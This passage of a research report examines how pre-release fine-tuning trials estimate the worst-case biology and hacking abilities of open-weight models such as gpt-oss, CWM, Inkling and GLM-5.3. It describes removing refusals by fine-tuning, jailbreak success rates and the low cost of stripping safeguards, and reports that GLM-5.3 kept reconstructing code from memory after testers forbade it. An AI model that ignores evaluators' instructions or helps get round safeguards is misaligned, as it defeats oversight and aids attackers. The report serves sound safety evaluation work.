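where C is the cost of undoing a safeguard in a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k describes how quickly the cost grows. The essay had no measurements of k. For sequence prediction, the table gives a k of 1.5 to 1.9 between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but only 0.7 to 1.2 between 650 million and 3 billion. If the later range continued, undoing the filter in a model the size of Evo 2 would cost roughly $300 to $1,600.

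That is a long extrapolation from one family of models, and language models may behave differently. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pre-training tokens to recover, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for language models. But computing costs would stop a determined attacker only if the estimate were far too low, and those costs are falling. By the essay's calculation, for the cost of breaking a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to be about $700,000 today if computing costs fall 4.2-fold a year, or about $27,000 if they fall 1.4-fold a year, the rate from cheaper hardware alone.

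### Estimating the gain from missing knowledge

A developer that has filtered its training data can use the documents it removed as a realistic attack dataset. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models this way. The developer can fine-tune the filtered model on increasing amounts of this material, with several seeds and schedules, and fit a curve to the results, without collecting any new dangerous material. Comparing small filtered and unfiltered models of the same size would also show how much ability the filter removed, although the gap would probably be larger at full size.

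Neither measurement gives an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning, because the removed documents come from the same public sources as the rest of the training data. An attacker may have laboratory records, expert demonstrations or text written by a stronger model, which could take the model beyond what an unfiltered version would have known. The developer can bring in specialists to write a small, high-quality dataset on a harmless subject of similar difficulty, filter that subject out of the training data as well, and compare the gain from fine-tuning on the specialists' dataset with the gain from ordinary documents. The difference would give the developer some idea of how much to raise its estimate to account for data it cannot test.

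If a filter leaves scattered fragments of hazardous knowledge in the training data, a few fine-tuning examples may be enough to make them useful. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with whether larger models need stricter filters. Until this has been measured, a developer that isn't sure how well its filter worked should test very small fine-tuning sets as well as large ones. A large gain from a few dozen examples would suggest that the filter missed more hazardous material than the ordinary test score indicated.

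## Trial fine-tuning by developers before release

Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one copy to stop refusing requests, another to be as good as possible at biology, and a third to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared these copies with other models and, in biology, with human experts.

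The team wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, with creating a known biological threat. The team also wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already do with open models.

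### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Budget alone does not distinguish those two cases. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might afford that, so the assumption rests mainly on attackers lacking expertise and data.

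Most attackers could not train a model the way the team did, with the private reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The trial left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and had already been trained on many software and research tasks.

### Refusals and biology

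To remove refusals, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After some tuning of the settings, its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly zero, and its scores held steady on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

OpenAI gave the biology copy further reinforcement learning with a web browser, training it to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. The training tasks came from public biology benchmarks (including part of WMDP), OpenAI's internal collections, and the browsing data used for its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used o3, its closed reasoning model, to insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

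There were four main tests:

- **Threat questions** ask for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **Tacit knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of things people usually learn from practice or from colleagues.
- **Published procedures** (ProtocolQA) has 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that are available online.
- **Unpublished procedures** (TroubleshootingBench) does the same with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online.

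The model scores in the table are percentages taken from an automatically written online summary that lists the chart values from the paper by Wallace and colleagues. They are consistent with the paper's text except on one small point about o3.

| Model | Threat questions | Tacit knowledge | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the trial | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
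| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, no refusals, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. On tacit knowledge, a panel of experts scored 80% when its most common answer to each question was counted, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. On published procedures, the median expert scored 42%.

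Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on the threat questions. On tacit knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training added only 0.3. The final copy gained less than 3 points on either test of faulty procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill.

Any user could also get some of the benefit of browsing without fine-tuning, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser and published a basic version of the tool. The step that added biology training raised scores by 0.3 to 4.6 points, which is a small gain for an attacker with this budget.

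The fine-tuned copy was roughly level with o3 on the first two tests and trailed it by 11.0 and 6.5 points on the others. (The paper's text puts the copy one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI ranks o3 first, but the difference is too small to matter.) The copy was within the margin of error of the three open models on the threat questions and about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. Its clearest lead over them was on unpublished procedures, where even the original gpt-oss beat all three open models. Every model far exceeded the experts on the threat questions except the original gpt-oss, which refused to answer. None matched the higher expert standard on the other tests.

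SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned copies did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The summary's figures fit that lead on three tests, but on virology the biology copy scored 36.4% and the DeepSeek system 44.8%. The copy trained only to stop refusing scored 42.2%, so the later steps may have lowered the score, though with 101 questions a difference of 6 points could easily be chance. A worst-case estimate should still use the best copy for each test, because an attacker can do the same.

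### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To test whether this weakened the model on biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture. If the reduction had weakened gpt-oss, it should have trailed o4-mini on biology, but the two did about equally well.

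The team concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety gain. It also suggested that attackers might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The evidence for the second point is weak because halving a dataset is a small change on the power-law curves described earlier. Even with the largest data exponent Bethune and colleagues found, 0.19, doubling the data removes only about 12% of the reducible loss.

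The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the documents that OpenAI removed entirely, since o4-mini's data may have gone through a similar filter. Those documents could matter more than extra copies of ordinary biology text, as the recovery of the filtered protein models showed. Wallace and colleagues list adding the removed documents back as a possible source of further gains.

### Why hacking scores barely moved

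The team trained the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared program or server to find hidden text. These challenges were high-school level, university level or unrated, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites with solutions and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

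The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned copy scored 3 points below o3 when a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A harder test required the model to chain several steps together in each of five simulated networks, and no model completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues explain that the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and from browsing, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained copy didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, guessing, and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively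 as an agent, which left less room for easy improvement. METR's earlier work on GPT-4 agents is consistent with this.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a precursor to o3. In one version, gpt-oss first reworded the transcripts to bring them closer to its own style. In another method, the model proposed several next actions and chose among them. None of the additional methods gained more than four points.

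The failed supervised fine-tuning makes a large hidden hacking ability seem less likely, because Jang and colleagues found that such training quickly recovered hidden abilities that reinforcement learning had missed. For biology, the team describes only reinforcement learning, which could have missed hidden abilities as it did in an experiment Jang and colleagues based on this trial. However, nothing suggests that gpt-oss was underperforming deliberately.

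### The extrapolation to 367 attempts

An attacker who can check whether an exploit works can simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using the formula

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the ordinary one for pass@k. If α is below 1, each further attempt adds less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Fitting the curve to the measured scores gave an answer of 367 attempts.

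To see how this works, set pass@k to 75 and solve for k:

k = [ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α)

If p is 8%, the expression in brackets is 16.6, so reaching 75% would take 17 independent attempts. If α is 0.476, the same calculation gives 367 attempts. The paper reports the answer but not the fitted constants, so these values of p and α are invented to match it. The table shows how much the answer changes if the score after 12 attempts stays at 24% but the other values differ slightly.

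| Success on one attempt | Success within 12 | α | Attempts needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 24% | 0.40 | 703 |
| 8.0% | 24% | 0.476 | 367 |
| 6.7% | 24% | 0.55 | 232 |

A three-point difference in the single-attempt score triples the number of attempts needed, so 367 is better read as "hundreds" than as a precise forecast. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it could never solve a fifth of them, its score could not pass 80%, and reaching 75% would take far more attempts than the curve implies.

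The target determines whether needing hundreds of attempts would stop an attacker. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many when searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines. On a live system, hundreds of failed attacks would probably attract attention.

### Which way the gaps bias the result

The team did not fine-tune the rival models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and gave them no browser in the main tests. When these models refused a request, the team used prompting tricks, which can lower accuracy. These choices understate what attackers could do with the rivals, and so exaggerate how much gpt-oss would add. Even with this advantage, gpt-oss had only a modest lead, so the conclusion that it did not greatly advance open models is fairly secure.

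That conclusion also depended on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released during the trial, and OpenAI cites their results as confirming that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

Leaving out the filtered documents can only make the worst-case estimate too low, by an unknown amount. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long training on biology papers, but an attacker on the scale assumed here could do far more training.

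The copy fine-tuned for hacking worked with simple tools, a terminal and a browser. It had no system for dividing a long attack among several agents, which other researchers have found helpful. This also makes the estimate too low, particularly for the simulated networks, where the model had to keep track of many steps. The training data was also incomplete, covering cryptography challenges well but containing no real, previously unknown software flaws.

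Proxy benchmarks could bias the estimate in either direction. A model may write good answers about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through it, and training on similar questions may raise test scores more than practical ability. But the tests may also miss dangerous things the model can do. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for single difficult steps, so they could not show whether someone could complete the whole process.

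Most of these gaps make gpt-oss look less capable than it could become. That matters more for the High threshold than for the comparison with open rivals. The best evidence that the model stayed below the threshold is its score of 28.2% on published procedures, compared with 54% for experts. Missing data and better tools would have to add about 26 points to match the experts, but everything the team tried had added less than 2. The model was also below o3, but this is less reassuring because o3 already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests.

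### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method before the release. METR worked from an early draft, a description of the training data, and test transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of published procedures, because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The synthetic data about faulty procedures also followed a recommendation from METR.

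METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 suggestions as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out capabilities, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for information, and none on mitigations. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR counts as only partly addressed and OpenAI lists among the points it clarified. OpenAI gives combined totals for all the outside reviewers, 11 of 22. The suggestions it rejected included wider use of best-of-N methods, which pick the best of several attempts. It expected little additional gain from them.

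The disagreement about criteria matters more than the count. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 and some experts, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

METR also points out that the review did not cover actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. This is a serious omission for open weights, since the start-up might intend no harm, and everyone else would benefit from its money and data.

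METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a passage comparing the published paper's discussion of thresholds with the earlier draft's.

### Later releases

OpenAI did not repeat the trial for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* explains that the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. Reusing the estimate is reasonable for a small change to a model that attackers already have, but it carries over every gap in the original.

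Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) describes tests of CWM, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta did not fine-tune the model for harm. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

Meta compared the unmodified CWM with three other open models. CWM solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11, Qwen3-Coder 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 7. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. On 12 exploitation challenges that Meta wrote, CWM solved one and the others solved one or two each. Meta concluded that CWM did no better than the other models in biology and chemistry.

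These results give a lower bound on CWM's abilities, and comparing models' lower bounds does not show which model would be most dangerous after fine-tuning. The assumption about unskilled users is also weak, because they can download a version that someone more skilled has modified. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, perhaps because of safety training, and acknowledged that a fuller evaluation would use malicious fine-tuning to overcome this.

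Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study before releasing Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company reports that it trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It found that these versions offered no new help with the tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI for dangerous capabilities and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

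Thinking Machines describes the study as eliciting worst-case capabilities, but the training it reports only removed refusals, as in the second row of the gpt-oss table. This kind of training would miss most of what browsing added on tacit knowledge, and anything an attacker could add with specialised data. The study is therefore good evidence of what Inkling can do without its safeguards, but much weaker evidence of what it could do after a determined attempt to make it dangerous.

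Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) report the results of dangerous-capability tests only in words, but they give exact scores for how well the released models handle harmful requests, including one of 98.6% for Inkling. An attacker can remove that behaviour, so the missing capability scores matter most for open weights.

| Release | Fine-tuning before release | Published | Not published |
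|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Refusals removed; biology and hacking training | Test scores, outline of data and methods, response to reviewers | Fine-tuned copies, internal datasets, High thresholds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No new trial | Reason for relying on the gpt-oss trial | No separate worst-case scores |
| CWM | None for harmful use | Scores of the unmodified model and three rivals | No estimate after fine-tuning |
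| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Refusals removed | Conclusions in words | Dangerous-capability scores, training details, budget |

Some of this secrecy protects the public, since releasing fine-tuned copies and hazardous training data would help attackers directly. The budget, the number of runs, and the scores before and after training would help them much less. Wallace and colleagues considered the risk of publishing their method and decided that an outline without the details was safe to share.

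## What happened to models after their weights were published

Once a model's weights are public, later results can show whether an estimate made before release was too low. The clearest example so far comes from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), a Chinese developer that published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, which starts from the same base model (the model before post-training). Comparing the two shows how far post-training alone can raise a model's hacking ability.

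### Two models from one base

In the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. The table shows Z.ai's own scores.

| Test | What it counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs completed | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line jobs completed | 4.6% | 28.3% |
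| CyberGym | Known flaws triggered | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym | Working attacks in 869 tasks, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards full control of a program | 24.4% | 54.4% |

The two versions of Terminal-Bench measure general skill as an agent, and the other tests concern hacking. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. In ExploitGym, the model has to go further and turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

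ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes the scoring in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw. The first points are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and later ones are for reading and writing its memory, controlling which instruction runs next, and running any code the attacker chooses.

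None of these hacking tests requires the model to discover an unknown flaw, which is harder to measure. A further CyberGym experiment did look for unknown flaws, and its 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed new ones after manual checks, according to *GLM-5.3*, noze's article on the new model's benchmarks.

The same post-training added 7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 24 on the harder version. GLM-5.2 could already do most of the older test's tasks, which left little room for improvement. A developer who tracked only that test would have missed most of the progress, so a fine-tuning trial should include some tests that the original model mostly fails.

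The gains were also uneven across the hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Its score for triggering known flaws rose by 7 points, but the number of working exploits it produced more than tripled. Z.ai may have been surprised by how well this training carried over to writing exploits. A forecaster who tests only the skill that the training targets would miss the larger gain.

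Z.ai describes its settings for the three hacking tests for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so different settings may explain part of the gap.

### Outside tests of the same two models

ExploitBench provides the best check on Z.ai's figures because two government bodies, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, ran it on both models. The Japanese institute's results and a comparison with other testers' results appear in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

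| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How the tester scored GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Combined results of three rounds |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | Best of three attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt |

All three found a gain of at least 30 points. CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 probably owes something to the extra attempts.

The Japanese institute also counted how often each model reached the most advanced of five stages, controlling the next instruction or running arbitrary code. GLM-5.3 reached it for 8 of the 41 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 (a closed model from Anthropic) for one, and GLM-5.2 for none. GLM-5.3's higher average therefore did not come just from more crashes. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

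In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 had scored lower than GLM-5.2, with 0.61 out of 16 compared with 2.80. The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings at once, including whether the model received its own earlier reasoning back at each step. GLM-5.3's submissions rose from 19 to 181 and its score to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37. The testers could not tell which setting had made the difference. Anyone who had trusted the first run would have concluded that post-training had made the model much worse at hacking. A developer testing a trial fine-tune could make the same mistake, because a newly trained copy may need different settings from the original.

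*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays Anthropic's ExploitBench results, which count only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted access to it because of its hacking ability.

A second Anthropic test had 100 tasks that required taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic sees this as evidence that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold, but four successes support that only weakly. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able, all four of their combined successes would come from GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time by chance. The ExploitBench results are much stronger evidence of a real change.

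Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, used longer attacks in its CyScenarioBench, which simulates whole networks. A model has to choose a route, complete steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios, though it often completed the first stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate and slightly different test.

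### Skill or memory

Some of the improvement could come from memorization. The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are public, and the Japanese institute warns that a model's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits. More post-training on security material would make this more likely.

Irregular found evidence of memorisation in another kind of test, where it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it notice what had changed. When Irregular forbade this in further tests, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Irregular had seen memorised code in closed models' answers too, so memorisation does not explain why GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.2, but it makes the absolute scores less trustworthy.

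The best evidence of ability on unfamiliar code comes from a less formal trial at Anthropic. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. One session isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but memory of published exploits can't explain the result.

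ExploitBench is also limited because it runs V8 by itself, without the barriers that a real browser puts between a web page and the rest of the computer. A full score therefore does not mean the model could break into someone's machine.

### How little the safeguards held back

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model with outside security partners. According to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training stays in the weights, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.ai released them under the MIT licence, which permits anyone to modify them.

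GLM-5.3's trained refusals were also weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own tests, reports that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. In the tests described below, CAISI had found the earlier GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests harder to get round.

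Removing all the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, costs about $1,200, according to a figure Vonk takes from Anthropic. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove them from a model with 70 billion parameters. A criminal group could easily afford even the higher amount.

Most attackers would not need to remove the models' refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused to build exploits in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, because nothing in those tasks was overtly malicious. GLM-5.3 likewise refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Removing refusals could therefore add very little to the models' hacking scores, as was the case for gpt-oss.

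### What the gain implies for other fine-tuners

Disappearing refusals, one of the four parts of a score change described at the start, can't explain the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. That leaves latent capability and new skill, which the published scores do not separate. Irregular's report suggests that at least some of the ability was latent. In tasks it failed to finish, GLM-5.2 had often got code to run, read protected memory or reached an internal network. Post-training may have made each step more reliable. In a ten-step attack, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing all ten from 11% to 60%. Sampling GLM-5.2 hundreds of times on the tasks that only GLM-5.3 solved would show how much it could already do.

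METR tentatively concluded from its GPT-4 agents that a model is hard to improve dramatically once a competent developer has trained it to act as an agent. The results for GLM-5.2 weaken that conclusion. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, yet further post-training more than doubled its score on ExploitBench. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, so its conclusion may still hold for fine-tuners with modest resources.

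GLM-5.3 shows that the base model could support much greater hacking ability, but not who else could have developed that ability or how much it would have cost. Z.ai had the staff who built the model, its own training systems and whatever data it had collected. An outsider who downloaded GLM-5.2 would have had none of these. Z.ai did not state in the model card how much computing the extra post-training took. On the scale in Concordia AI and Z.ai's joint framework, the result applies to the top tier of well-resourced actors.

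Outsiders have beaten Z.ai's scores, apparently by using better tools rather than by fine-tuning. The security company NSFOCUS built a system around GLM-5.2, with workflows based on the methods of its in-house attack team. It reports that this system solved 93.6% of CyberGym's tasks, 16 points more than Z.ai got from the same model and 9 more than Z.ai got from GLM-5.3. When NSFOCUS switched to GLM-5.3, its score rose by only 1.4 points, to 95.0%.

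NSFOCUS was advertising its own product, and its settings differed from Z.ai's. But if the figures are right, an outsider improved GLM-5.2's score on this test more by giving it better tools than Z.ai did by retraining it. A pre-release trial that fine-tunes a model but runs it with basic tools, as OpenAI's hacking trial did, would miss this kind of gain. The results also show that CyberGym is now so easy that it can't distinguish between strong systems. With NSFOCUS's tools, the two GLM models score almost the same on it, though one is much better than the other at building exploits.

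Fine-tuning by outsiders has clearly added ability in some cases. In 2025, researchers outside Alibaba fine-tuned versions of its Qwen3 model and raised the models' scores on the hacking test Cybench. Black and colleagues improved Evo 2's handling of viruses that its developers had excluded from training. Both models were initially weak at these tasks, which made them easier to improve than a model like GLM-5.2 would be.

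The release of GLM-5.3 also lets outsiders record its successful attacks and fine-tune smaller models on them, a form of distillation. The smaller models might never match GLM-5.3, but they could run on much cheaper hardware. A worst-case estimate for an older open model therefore becomes too low when a stronger model that can supply demonstrations appears, even though the older model's weights have not changed.

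### Modified models in circulation

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (November 2026) that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, hosted more than 6,500 modified models in July. This count shows that people often modify published models, but it is little help in judging what the modified models can do.

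Counts of modified models include many near-identical copies of a few popular originals. People upload the same modified model in several file formats and sizes, and each upload can count separately. Quantised versions, which store the weights with less precision to save memory, usually add no ability. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 quantised versions and only 3 fine-tuned ones. But the count of fine-tuned versions depends on uploaders saying which model they started from, and it leaves out private copies, such as a good hacking model that a criminal group has little reason to publish.

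Cost may also explain why GLM-5.3 has so few fine-tuned versions. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 750 gigabytes, more memory than most hobbyists can afford to rent for long. Small models have far more fine-tuned versions because almost anyone can make them.

Download counts are no better as a measure. The same page showed 410,074 downloads in a month, compared with more than 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. Ranking models by downloads would make gpt-oss-120b the greater concern, even though it is older than GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated above the other open models at the time. Automated systems may also download the same weights repeatedly, and a single downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

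Measuring the capabilities of modified models requires running them, as Young did to measure how often other people's edited copies still refused. A similar test of hacking or biology skill on the strongest modified copies of each major model would show whether outsiders have already exceeded the developer's estimate. Because the test would miss private copies, it could show that an estimate was too low but couldn't confirm that it was high enough.

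Reported attacks are another possible source of evidence. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reports is fair evidence against an immediate wave of damage, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any, and a month is a short time for an attacker to plan an intrusion and for someone to discover it. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud systems they had taken over, where no developer could observe them.

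### Checking forecasts against events

A proper check requires a prediction made before release, and no public prediction existed for GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for hacking or safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledges that it expected slower progress in hacking, but does not give the expected score in the model card.

Simple rules applied in June can still be checked against the 54% that GLM-5.2 scored on ExploitBench two months later. Taking its June score of 24% as the worst case would have been 30 points too low. Adding the 8 points that METR gained by improving a GPT-4 agent would have given 32%, and adding the 25 points that METR attributed to OpenAI's own post-training would have given 49%. The second estimate was close partly by luck, since METR used different tasks and a much older model. But the larger margin was the right kind of comparison, because it also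 measured what a developer's full post-training can add.

A forecast based on the gap between open and closed models would also have done well. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. If open models stayed four months behind, an open model in August should have matched the best closed models of April, such as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 nearly did in Anthropic's tests, and CAISI again estimated a lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne. But the forecast depends heavily on the lag chosen. The UK's AISI put GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. A seven-month lag would have predicted only the ability of January's closed models, and even Opus 4.6, released in February, scored zero on the harder of Anthropic's two tests.

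This kind of forecast predicts how capable the best open model from any developer will be, not how much someone could improve a particular set of weights. GLM-5.3 happened to provide evidence on both because Z.ai reused its base model.

Judgements about open models can also go out of date quickly. On 2 October, the Japanese institute published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open models. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August. The institute tested the newer model and published the much higher result on 30 October. Z.ai has released updates at a similar pace before. TechBriefly (2026) describes GLM-5.1, released in April, as a post-training refinement of GLM-5, which came out in February.

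OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss would be easier to check than most, because the company published its test scores and described the assumed attacker. Outsiders have had well over a year to improve the model. OpenAI, or a tester with access to its private benchmarks, could run the strongest public versions on the same tests and repeat the original fine-tuning trial with current methods and tools. If a public version beat OpenAI's fine-tuned copy, the difference in scores would directly measure how far the estimate fell short. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

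## How release decisions use the estimates

To decide whether to publish a model, a developer must choose a standard to compare the worst-case estimate with. An absolute threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a published model must not reach, whatever else is available. Under a marginal-risk standard, the developer assesses how much the release would add to what existing models and tools already make possible.

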